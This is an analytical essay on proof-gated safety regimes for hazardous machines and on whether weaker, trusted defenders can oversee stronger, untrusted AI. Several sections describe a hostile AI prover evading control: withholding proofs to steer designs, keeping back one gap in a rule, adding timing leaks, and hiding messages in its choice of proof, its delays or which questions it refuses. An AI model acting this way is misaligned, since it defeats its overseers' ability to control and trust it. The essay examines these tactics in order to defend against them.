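They would be safer if they relaxed a rule only when the AI gave them a counterexample, a case in which the rule fails. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it. In SymCrypt, a line of code asserted that a certain number was always less than 3,329. An agent found a case in which it was exactly 3,329, and then proved that it was never larger. People could check the case themselves, and the corrected statement was harmless. For the synthesiser, a counterexample would be a reason to fix the machine and keep the rule.

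A hostile AI prover could also influence the design by withholding proofs. If engineers are considering two gates, it could prove one correct within an hour and stall on the other. The proven gate would meet its specification, but the AI might have favored it because of a weakness that the specification doesn't cover.

Defenders can reduce this influence by having weaker, trusted AI write and prove a simple version of the gate, even if it runs slowly. They can then ask the stronger AI for a faster version and a proof that it always gives the same answers. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of optimisation. Agents found faster versions of 156 of VERINA's 189 reference programs and proved each one equivalent to the original. The original program served as the specification, so nobody had to write a new one.

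If the stronger AI then refuses to help, the defenders lose speed but keep a working gate. The loss may be small, since the average speed-up was only about 12% when Ye and colleagues optimised 17 larger applications this way. The main risk is that a hostile AI could supply a faster version that leaks secrets through its timing, because an equivalence proof covers only the answers, not the time taken to produce them. Defenders may do better to keep the slow version of a gate that handles secret keys.

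Withholding is less of a threat to proofs that defenders already have, because a hostile AI can't take them back and they will still pass the same check years later. Defenders therefore have good reason to collect the proofs they need while capable systems are still cooperating, along with proofs for a few simpler fallback designs.

### Concurrency, timing and hardware

The large AI projects of 2026 mostly dealt with programs that do one thing at a time. Many real systems are *concurrent*, meaning several parts run at once and can interfere with one another. If two parts each take 10 steps, the steps can happen in 184,756 possible orders. With 20 steps each, there are about 138 billion. A proof can cover every order without listing them all, but somebody has to work out what stays true no matter which part runs next.

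Aeneas, the tool behind the SymCrypt proofs, doesn't support concurrency. Anthropic's library proofs cover only single-threaded programs, according to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report on the project. A gate's designers can avoid much of this problem by making it handle one request at a time. That would be fine for a DNA synthesiser, but probably too slow for a data centre with thousands of chips.

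Timing leaks can affect even the simplest gate. Suppose a machine checks a 16-byte secret code one byte at a time and stops at the first mistake. An attacker who measures the delay can tell how many bytes were right, and so can find the code in at most 4,096 guesses. Without the leak, the attacker might have to try all of the about 3 × 10³⁸ possible codes. A proof that the machine accepts only the correct code would be true with or without the leak.

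SymCrypt's programmers write code that should take the same time whatever the secret is, but the proofs don't cover timing, and Microsoft tests for leaks instead. Ho and colleagues mention that researchers using the specialised language Jasmin have proved that some cryptographic code resists timing attacks. Such proofs are therefore possible in principle, but Jasmin programmers control the individual machine instructions, and few other programmers write code that way.

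All these proofs also depend on the hardware behaving as expected. The SymCrypt team wrote descriptions of more than 100 special processor operations, based largely on the manufacturers' manuals, and tested many of them against real chips. A mistake in a manual that the tests missed would carry over into the proofs.

Security hardware can itself have flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports one in Caliptra, a design for a chip's *root of trust*, the component that checks other software before it runs. Remote attestation relies on components of this kind. The flaw was in the firmware update process and could have let the chip run unchecked firmware. Verification might have caught it, but only if the proof had covered that process.

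Pumps, valves and tamper sensors are further from what these projects have done. AI could probably prove within weeks that a synthesiser's software never tells the machine to make an unapproved strand. Engineers would still have to measure whether the pumps and valves carry out the software's commands correctly, including after years of wear. Cheaper proofs do little to reduce the cost of those measurements.

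## Whether weaker systems can write the right specifications

Google DeepMind's agents proved the security of Signal's encryption code in only four weeks, and the people on the project spent most of their effort on specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes their main lesson as "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

A program can't check a specification the way it checks a proof, because it would need a formal statement of what people want. If defenders had that statement, they would use it as the specification. So when a stronger untrusted AI proposes a specification, defenders have to understand it well enough to see what it leaves out.

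### A correct proof of an incomplete rule

Suppose a manufacturer puts a proof gate on insulin pumps. An engineer writes the rule that no single dose may exceed 5 units. An AI supplies control software with a valid proof that the software follows the rule. The software then delivers 5 units every minute, and after an hour the patient has received 300 units, which could easily be fatal.

The engineer adds a limit of 20 units in any four hours. This excludes the lethal software, but a pump that never delivers any insulin satisfies both rules, and its patient could die too. A further rule could require a dose whenever blood sugar is high, but then the world model has to cover faulty sensors. Somebody has to think of each of these cases, and nobody can tell from the proofs that one is missing.

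A rule can also be empty, meaning that every system satisfies it because its conditions can never be met. *The proof is in the spec* (2026), by Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus of the verification company Runtime Verification, describes an example. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The system translated the claim into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, every pump satisfies a rule about what it does when blood sugar is both above 10 and below 4.

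### Where verified systems have failed

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three distributed systems, programs that run across several computers, whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were where verified code met unverified code, and the proofs relied on false assumptions about the unverified code. Three were in specifications. One specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a version that repeated requests could still have passed verification.

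Fonseca's team then built a testing tool aimed at these weak points, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. This is encouraging for weaker systems, because testing a proof's assumptions takes far less skill than producing the proof.

Even a published standard doesn't guarantee a correct specification. In February 2026, CE Labs wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of its cryptographic library, libcrux. Symbolic Software (2026) replied with three bugs, two of them in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies were quarreling publicly, so this is one side's account, but anyone can check the specification against the standard. Most gates will have no published standard to check their specifications against.

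Researchers sometimes find specification errors when they turn a written proof into a machine-checked one. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a gate for the long-term memory of AI agents in *PerMIT*. They had to correct the gate's specification while translating their proofs into Lean, and they list ten differences between the Lean model and the written one.

Their theorem also shows how a correct guarantee can fall short of what users expect. PerMIT lets a value reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or approved that exact value for that tool. The approval doesn't depend on the call's purpose or its other contents. Jiang and colleagues state this limit openly, but few users would read it. Suppose a family lets its agent email a passport number to a consulate, and later email an arrival time to a hotel. The passport number and the hotel's address are now both approved for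 email, so the agent could send the number to the hotel without asking again, and the theorem would still hold.

The Signal proof has similar limits. It covers conversations between two people but not group chats, according to Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* The proof is about the encryption library, so it probably wouldn't expose code added to the app to copy messages.

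### Specifications written by AI

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped verify the seL4 microkernel and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may feel safer than they are. Inc. Russia reports this warning and a similar one from Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis. Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more flaws by testing the verified code. Both companies have a commercial interest in these warnings because they sell human expertise or testing, but recent measurements support the warnings.

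Tolmach and Klaus collected several examples of AI-written specifications that passed checks but didn't match what they were meant to describe. In one benchmark, AI models' descriptions of how real systems behave scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. Asked to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the research paper that introduced etcd's protocol. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with etcd. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

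The study that gave the 3ˣ = 5 example found such silent corrections in every specialised translation model it tested. The models that were best at translating true statements made them most often, possibly because training that rewards finished proofs also rewards statements that are easier to prove. Newer general models may do better, but defenders can't assume that specification errors will disappear as AI improves at formal work.

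Proofs, by contrast, have become cheap. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in a benchmark at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. According to the paper, it is not yet known how much of this carries over to customer code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

The weaker side doesn't have to write every specification, though. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that starts with contracts for a library's main functions and a fixed set of trusted facts. The system wrote all the internal specifications and proofs for curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $467. If the AI writes a wrong specification for an internal function, either that function fails to meet it or the proof about the main function fails. At worst,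 the defenders lose some time. They can therefore accept internal specifications from an untrusted AI and review only the top-level contracts and the trusted facts.

That can still be a lot of reading. At 100 lines a day, a single reviewer would need more than a year to read the 26,000 lines that the Signal proof assumes are correct. The lines that describe processor instructions are easier to check, since engineers can test them against a real chip.

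Defenders can also favour rules that don't depend on what a program is for. "Never writes outside its own memory" means the same thing for a web browser and an insulin pump, so experts can write the rule once and spend years checking it for mistakes. Writing a rule that limits the pump's insulin dose, however, requires someone who understands diabetes.

### How a weaker side can test a specification

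Defenders can't prove that a specification says what they meant, but they can look for evidence that it doesn't.

One way to test a specification is to put known bugs back into the code and see whether the specification excludes them. ETV Bharat reports that AlphaProof Code proved two broken versions of Signal's code insecure, and that both contained real flaws that developers had fixed earlier. The specification was strong enough to exclude both flaws, but two is a small sample. A specification that excluded only half of all such flaws would pass a test with two random ones a quarter of the time. Defenders would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the specification excludes at least 95% of such flaws. Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody has already found.

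Defenders can also ask the prover to disprove a claim. Ganguly and colleagues label each generated specification in their training data with a machine-checked proof or refutation. If an AI refutes a rule that engineers believed, either the code or the rule is wrong. Defenders can also ask for a proof that a rule's assumptions contradict each other, which would have exposed the mistake about 3ˣ = 5. But these checks don't detect a rule that is true but too weak. The lethal pump does keep every dose to 5 units, so its rule can't be refuted.

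To find weak rules, defenders can ask an AI to write a program that follows a rule but does something terrible. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports that the developers of a verified code translator tested their agents' work in a similar way, and found it "cheap and effective" to have a different agent attack each claim.

A stronger untrusted AI could be very useful here, because people can check what it finds. If it produces the lethal pump program with a proof that the program obeys the rule, people can see that 300 units an hour is too much without trusting the AI. But defenders learn very little when it reports no more gaps, because a hostile AI could report nine harmless gaps in a rule and keep the tenth for itself. Asking rival systems helps only if at least one of them finds the tenth gap and reports it.

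Several AI systems could independently write the specification from the same plain-language description. A prover would then either show that two versions are equivalent or find a case where they disagree, and a person would decide which version is right in that case. This would be a good way to catch mistakes and deliberate omissions by individual systems, but it would miss anything that all the systems misunderstood or that the description left out.

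All these methods leave the final judgement to a reviewer, and reviewers make mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus report that in one study of specifications for Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. If two judges made independent mistakes, they would both miss only a sixteenth of the failures, but AI models trained on similar data probably miss many of the same ones.

Reviewers can concentrate on the rules where a mistake would be dangerous. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests separating the states a system must avoid from the goals it should reach. The DNA synthesiser has one rule against releasing unapproved strands and another requiring it to finish the approved strands people order. If the second rule were wrong, customers would soon complain, so reviewers can spend most of their time on the first. The rules for an insulin pump are harder to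 separate this way, because doing nothing is also dangerous.

Finally, defenders can compare a running system with its formal model. *From Specs to Apps* (Said, Morio, et al., 2026) did this for Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web. The researchers recorded what the apps sent and which cryptographic functions they called, and a monitoring program reported any step that the model didn't allow. An early mismatch showed that their model of Signal, adapted from a published one, lacked a cryptographic key update that the real app performs before its first message, so they repaired the model.

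They then deliberately added faults. The monitor detected a missing signature check in both apps. It also detected a leaked secret when they sent it in an extra message or added it as a new field. But it accepted the secret in the text of a chat message, because the model allows any text there.

Monitoring also misses whatever the recording doesn't capture, such as timing leaks, and any code that doesn't run during the test. Said and Morio assume the app is honest but may contain bugs, since a malicious app could send data through a function that nobody records.

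### Asking for a unique answer

Ammann's proposal for limiting a hostile AI's answer to one bit of information requires two proofs. The first shows that the answer meets the specification, and the second shows that no other answer does.

Suppose a grid operator needs 90 megawatts from two power stations and asks for the cheapest combination. Running the first at a megawatts costs a² euros an hour, and running the second at b megawatts costs 2b². Since b = 90 − a, the total cost is 5,400 + 3(a − 60)² euros an hour. The last term is zero only when a is 60, which proves that 60 megawatts from the first station and 30 from the second is the cheapest combination, and the only one.

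Small changes to the problem allow more than one acceptable answer. If both stations charge the same price per megawatt, every split costs the same. There are 91 splits in whole megawatts, so the AI's choice can carry about 6.5 bits. If the operator instead accepts any cost within 1% of the minimum, the first station can run at any whole number of megawatts from 56 to 64, and the choice among those nine options can carry just over three bits.

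Defenders can almost never achieve uniqueness for software, because anyone can add an instruction that does nothing and get a different program with the same behaviour. They could ask for the shortest program that meets the specification, and the first in alphabetical order if several tie. Only one program fits that description, but someone would have to prove that no shorter program works, which usually means ruling out an astronomical number of candidates. A theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that the proof may not exist, because a fixed set of sound axioms can't prove, for any program past a certain length, that it is the shortest one that prints its output.

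For programs, defenders have only Ammann's fallback of limiting how much information the choice of program can carry. They could run each program through a small trusted tool that standardises names and spacing, but this would still leave a great deal of freedom in how the program is written.

The one-bit limit also fails if the AI can send information alongside its answer. A true statement can have many different proofs, so the AI's choice of proof can carry a much longer message than the answer does. Defenders should let only the checker read the proof, then delete it. They should release answers at fixed times, because the AI could otherwise send a message through its delays. Information also adds up over repeated questions. An AI that answers 990 questions out of 1,000 can convey about 78 bits through its choice of which ten to refuse.

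A unique answer doesn't help if the specification is wrong. If the operator forgot to include the 50-megawatt limit on the line from the first station, the unique answer would overload the line. A hostile AI that helped write the specification could have left out that limit on purpose. The proposal is therefore most useful for well-defined problems that defenders can state themselves but can't solve.

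### The bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds called the idea of a provably unpickable mechanical lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Goldhaber, a supporter of the approach, took the bet, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

To stay in the bet, Goldhaber needs a verified design and three copies by the end of 2026. The design must also allow at least a thousand different keys, and lockpickers must be able to study it in advance. Goldhaber then wins if experts make credible attempts by the end of 2027 and fail. If the outcome is unclear or nobody makes a serious attempt, both bettors give half of their stake to charity. A moderator of LessWrong, the forum where they made the bet, settles disputes.

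Goldhaber lowered the estimated chance of winning to below 10% but did not concede, because AI might still speed up the work. At these stakes Goldhaber needs a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, to break even, so the bet was then roughly fair or somewhat unfavourable. As of July 2026, the discussion on *Provably Safe AI* recorded neither a lock nor a settlement. With the deadline a few weeks away, Hatfield-Dodds looks very likely to win. But if nobody seriously tried to build the lock, the result will be better evidence of how much interest the idea attracted than of whether it can work.

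In the discussion of the terms, one commenter asked whether "picking" includes using a custom device that does something no lockpicker has thought of. Another replied that any specification will have holes its authors didn't anticipate, and that defining picking well is a large part of the task. They suggested letting the arbiter decide whether the definition in the proof is adequate.

Omohundro proposed physically separating the part of a lock that senses the key's shape from the part that checks it, so that a partly correct key reveals nothing. Ordinary locks do both in the same place, which lets pickers work out one pin at a time. A lock with five pins and ten possible heights for each has 100,000 possible keys, but a picker who can feel when each pin is right needs at most 50 tries.

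Suppose engineers build such a lock and prove that it opens only for the right pattern. The theorem would be true, but a burglar could still open the lock by trying every pattern with a key-shaped device with adjustable cuts, which a commenter had already imagined. At one pattern per second, trying all 100,000 would take less than 28 hours, and trying the bet's minimum of a thousand would take 17 minutes. The engineers could fix this with more possible patterns or a delay after each wrong one, but only if somebody thought of the device first.

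### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Other researchers have looked for limits on what a trusted system can do even when the specification is perfectly clear. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of the following properties at certain tasks, including program verification:

- *Accurate:* the system never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know".
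- *Trusted:* some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- *Human-level:* whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The proof adapts the work of Gödel and Alan Turing. Let A be a system that judges whether a program stops on every input. Let G be a program that receives another program P and a record T of A's working. G checks whether T is a genuine run of A that ends with the verdict that P stops on every input. If it isn't, G stops. If it is, G runs P on the input (P, T) and returns a different result from P's.

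If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly determined that P stops. People who trust A can use this argument to prove that G always stops. But A can never reach the same verdict. If it did, someone could give G a copy of itself and the record of A's run, and G would have to return a result different from its own, which is impossible. An accurate A therefore has to return "don't know" for a program that people can easily prove will stop.

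Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, provided that A always finishes and never enters such a state itself. They also prove a version with a time limit, so the problem remains even though real computers have limits. For any number of steps N, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't stop within N steps, but A needs almost N steps to reach that conclusion.

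The consequences for a proof gate are mild, though, because the gate can refuse G without letting anything harmful through. G is also an unusual program because it is built around the system that has to judge it, whereas the software in an insulin pump, for example, contains no copy of its verifier. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that training a new version of A to handle G wouldn't remove the limit, because someone could build another G around the new version.

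The theorem also doesn't show that people can outthink a stronger AI. The human proof assumes that A is accurate, so it may be wrong if A has a hidden flaw. A separate checker could make the same assumption and accept the same proof. The theorem takes the list of harmful states as given and doesn't address how to decide what belongs on it.

The theorem might matter when defenders update the trusted system itself. If the new software for a gate calls the trusted AI, that AI may be unable to certify the software, even if the software is safe. The defenders would then need a second system, or their own argument that assumes the trusted AI is accurate.

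## Whether enforcement gaps can be found and closed in time

Even if the specification is correct, attackers may reach a forbidden result through code that no proof covers or a machine that has no gate. Defenders have to close these enforcement gaps before attackers use them. AI has made finding flaws much faster but has done far less to speed up the installation of fixes, and each affected machine stays vulnerable until its owner installs one.

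### The life of a gap

In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model also built a working attack, which forges the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Suppose a DNA synthesiser relies on the same library to check that its list of approved sequences comes from the biosafety board. An attacker could forge the board's certificate and approve a lethal sequence. Closing the gap would take five steps:

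1. *Discovery:* somebody finds the flaw and confirms that it is real.
2. *Repair:* the library's programmers correct the code without breaking other software that uses it.
3. *Renewed proof:* if a proof covers the library, somebody has to prove the new version correct.
4. *Distribution:* the synthesiser's manufacturer tests an update, signs it and sends it out.
5. *Installation:* each laboratory installs the update, perhaps after finishing its current orders.

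If these steps take 1, 10, 5, 4 and 60 days, the gap stays open for 80 days. An AI that did the first three instantly would only reduce that to 64 days.

### Finding flaws

The August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge provides a baseline. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real software, and seven teams entered AI systems that had to find and repair them without human help. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, reports that each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems searched 54 million lines of code and together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task.

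The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C. The C result matters more for gates because much of the software built into devices is written in C.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the far more capable Mythos Preview to selected organisations through *Project Glasswing* (2026), so that they could secure important software before attackers had similar AI. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

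It is less clear how much of this came from a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). On about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, which was minor.

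If older models can find most flaws, weaker defenders can make up for some of their disadvantage by searching more. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw each time it reads the code. If the readings were independent, 22 of them would give a 90% chance of finding it. But a model tends to miss the same flaws each time, so repeated readings would help less than this.

More recent evidence shows a larger difference between models on *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks one of its own rules, often without crashing. Logic bugs are especially dangerous in a gate. For example, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists a flaw in wolfSSL that let anyone forge a certain type of signature by setting two numbers to zero.

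Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested models on 21 known logic bugs, using source code from before the bugs were fixed. Help Net Security reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2, released about a year later, found 15. Newer models recognised many of the older bugs from their training, but on the nine bugs that no model recognised, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. The sample is small, but it suggests that a defender whose trusted AI is a year old would miss many flaws that the newest AI can find.

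Claude Mythos 5 also found many more bugs when it was told which rule to check. With only the source code, it found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code and eight by trying to write an informal proof that the code was correct. When it was also given the rule each program was supposed to follow, it found 20 by review and all 21 by attempting a proof. A proof gate already requires people to write down such rules, so defenders could also use them to search the surrounding code. Attackers would get the same help if they obtained the rules.

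### Repairs wait for people

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of repairs for only 629.

By late May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and released 97 repairs, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Over the next five months, they therefore received between six and seven new reports for every repair they released. The number of reported flaws without a repair tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The comparison is rough because the November totals leave out many duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), and because maintainers had not had long to deal with the newest reports.

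In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (June 2026) found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which will let outsiders confirm later that nobody has altered the description. Until Anthropic releases the descriptions, outsiders can't judge how serious the unrepaired flaws are.

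The delay has ordinary causes. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they have to read every report, decide how serious it is, and make sure that a repair doesn't break other people's programs. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that curl now receives security reports at twice the rate of a year ago.

A company can move faster with its own software. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The manufacturer of a proof gate could also pay people to handle reports, and a well-designed gate would have only tens of thousands of lines of code to maintain. But if the gate uses an open-source library with a flaw, the manufacturer may have to wait for the library's maintainers to fix it or make the repair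 itself.

Defenders can also remove code instead of repairing it. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Claude searched 25 open-source projects for code that attackers could reach unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature without logging in, even though the feature was off by default. The next version put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who hadn't logged in. Those people can no longer exploit any flaw in that code, including flaws that only a stronger AI could find, so removing code is especially useful to weaker defenders.

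### Proving the changed code again

A proof applies to one exact version of a program. If a programmer changes a line, the old proof may fail for the new version, even if both versions are safe. Engineers call the work of keeping proofs up to date *proof maintenance*.

Proofs can also stop working when nobody has changed the program. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for moving data in memory that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. A newer version of the proof software searched for arguments differently and could no longer complete the proof for the unchanged code. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and kept postponing it. An AI agent did it in about an hour, with a few hints. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells verification tools, but the repaired proof is public.

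Larger projects have also become faster. According to a presentation from Lean, Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days instead of the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs when definitions changed, and Sergey worked out new proof strategies where needed.

When Anthropic and the company Theorem verified 123 open-source libraries in autumn 2026, Claude combined several of these jobs. According to РБК-Україна, it fixed the bugs it found while trying to write proofs, then proved the corrected code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude prepared repairs for hundreds of bugs. One bug, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files, could make a program write outside its own memory. The project's proofs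 hold for every input of up to 64 megabytes, so a similar error can't remain hidden in the code they cover. The maintainers still have to accept and release each repair.

Proofs reduce but don't eliminate the repairs that defenders need to make. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes how testing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The program's proof did not cover the runtime. A flaw like this can affect many verified programs at once, and their owners all need a new version even though the proofs haven't changed.

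Requiring a new proof for each update can also delay urgent repairs, because the gate will reject a good repair until its proof is complete. A laboratory can switch off its synthesiser for a day while an AI finishes the proof, but a hospital can't do the same with a patient's insulin pump. Manufacturers of such devices could prepare a simple backup program with its own proof in advance, and switch to it while they repair the main one. The backup would have to avoid the faulty code, or the same attack would work on it.

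### Installing the repair

Organisations were slow to install patches before AI found so many new flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an official from the US health research agency ARPA-H as saying in 2025 that health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* gives an overall average of 252 days, much longer than the 60 to 90 days quoted for other sectors, so the two articles probably measure different things. It also reports that attackers need only about five days to exploit a vulnerability.

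AI can make attackers faster still. Once a repair is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Releasing a repair therefore helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it.

A proof-gated regime could shorten this delay because a gate can be designed to work only with the latest update. If a synthesiser's list of approved sequences expired every seven days, and the board sent new lists only to machines with current software, no working synthesiser with an intact gate could be more than a week behind. But a faulty update or an attack on the board's server could stop every synthesiser within a week.

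The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows why this is a serious concern. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update meant to help detect new attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike said the outage was not a cyberattack. It withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

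Companies usually reduce this risk by installing an update on a few machines first. If a manufacturer updates 1% of its machines on the first day, 9% on the second and the rest on the third, a bad update will probably stop only a few of them. But this schedule also leaves 90% of the machines without a good update for two days, and an attacker may need only hours to exploit the gap.

Proofs could make it safer to release updates faster. The manufacturer could prove that the new version gives the same answer as the old one to every request, except those that exploit the flaw. This would catch a mistake that made the gate reject legitimate requests. It wouldn't show whether the update fits in an older machine's memory, so engineers would still need to test the update on real equipment.

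### What attackers could do in the meantime

Project Glasswing gave defenders about two months' head start before Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, in June. That was about as long as the shortest typical installation time in the ARPA-H official's figures. At the time of the release, Anthropic's dashboard showed repairs for only 97 of the open-source flaws the company had reported. Most of the head start had gone into finding and reporting flaws.

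Anthropic still gives defenders special access through its October programme, which has three tiers. The least restricted tier is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight systems. Restricting access this way can keep the best models from weaker attackers for a while, but it doesn't protect against a developer's own untrusted system or a rival state with equally strong AI.

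Weaker attackers can still use whatever AI they can get. They might combine automated tools with cheap open models, or buy illegally resold access to better ones. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of attacks over the next two years. It expected this to come mainly from improvements to existing methods.

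If attackers mostly improve existing methods, known protections should still stop many of the weakest attacks, even if defenders have no better AI than the attackers. But stopping most attacks may not be enough for a gate on a very dangerous machine. If good practice stops 99% of attempts, ten out of 1,000 still succeed, and a single lethal strand of DNA could be a disaster.

The agency's forecast is less reliable for stronger attackers, who may use flaws that nobody else knows about. It also came more than two years before Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in three of ten attempts, while other models never did. But Quinn, a journalist at Digit, reports that the tests couldn't establish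 whether Mythos Preview could seriously threaten well-defended systems.

### Machines that have no gate

Owners can download a software fix in minutes, but new hardware has to be manufactured and delivered. *Provably Safe AI* predicted that AI would replace flawed software rapidly, but called replacing insecure hardware "a much larger project". AI can help design a chip with a proof gate, but a factory still needs months to produce it. In the discussion of the essay, Omohundro gave the example of voting machines, in which hackers found flaws in August 2024, too late to fix before that year's election.

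A manufacturer could add a gate to some older synthesisers through a software update. That would help protect a laboratory's synthesiser from misuse by outsiders. It wouldn't stop an owner who wants to make a forbidden strand, because the owner can refuse the update or reinstall the old software. Older AI chips have the same problem if nothing in the hardware forces them to check for a proof.

Governments could instead require owners to replace their machines sooner. Suppose 10,000 synthesisers are evenly spread in age from zero to ten years, and owners normally replace each one after ten. If every new synthesiser has a gate, 5,000 without one will still be in use after five years. A law that required replacement after four years would remove all the ungated machines within four years, if owners obeyed and factories could make the new ones in time. But people who wanted to misuse a synthesiser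 would be the least likely to hand it in, and they could also buy one from an owner who should have scrapped it.

Cryptographic keys offer another partial control. If someone extracts the secret key from a secure chip, the manufacturer can *revoke* it by telling other computers to reject anything signed with it. A business could then refuse to deal with an AI agent whose gate depended on that chip. Revoking a key works well when an attacker needs other people's cooperation, but it doesn't stop the chip from running a program offline or affect machines that never had a key.

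Restricting supplies could stop some of the remaining ungated machines from working. DNA synthesisers use up special chemicals, which suppliers could sell only to laboratories with registered, gated machines. Ungated machines would eventually run out of them, unless their owners had a stockpile or could make the chemicals themselves. Computer chips are much harder to control this way because they need little besides electricity, cooling and occasional spare parts.

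New chip factories outside the regime are the hardest case. A rival state might build them to avoid having gates on its chips. Advanced factories depend on machines that very few companies can make, so export controls could slow construction. But the controls might also encourage the state to develop its own machines. Even a factory that can't make the newest chips may still make useful older ones.

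Old chips can also become more dangerous, even if nobody makes any more of them. Suppose 100,000 ungated chips remain in use, and each year better software halves the computing power needed for a given harmful task. After three years, those chips could do work that would have needed 800,000 such chips at the start. A replacement schedule that looks fast enough when it begins may therefore leave too many ungated chips in use before it ends.

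## How large a capability gap the approach can tolerate

An attacker's extra skill matters much more in some of the defenders' jobs than in others, so no single number describes the capability gap that a proof-gated regime can tolerate.

| Job | Gap it can tolerate | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Checking proofs | Any gap, if the trusted base is sound | Attackers can't find a flaw in the checker, the chip or the cryptography |
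| Producing proofs | A large one: perhaps a year for a small gate, and more if stronger AI supplies the proofs | At least one capable system keeps cooperating |
| Writing specifications | A small one for rules about health or harm, a larger one for general rules such as memory safety | Reviewers notice what a rule leaves out |
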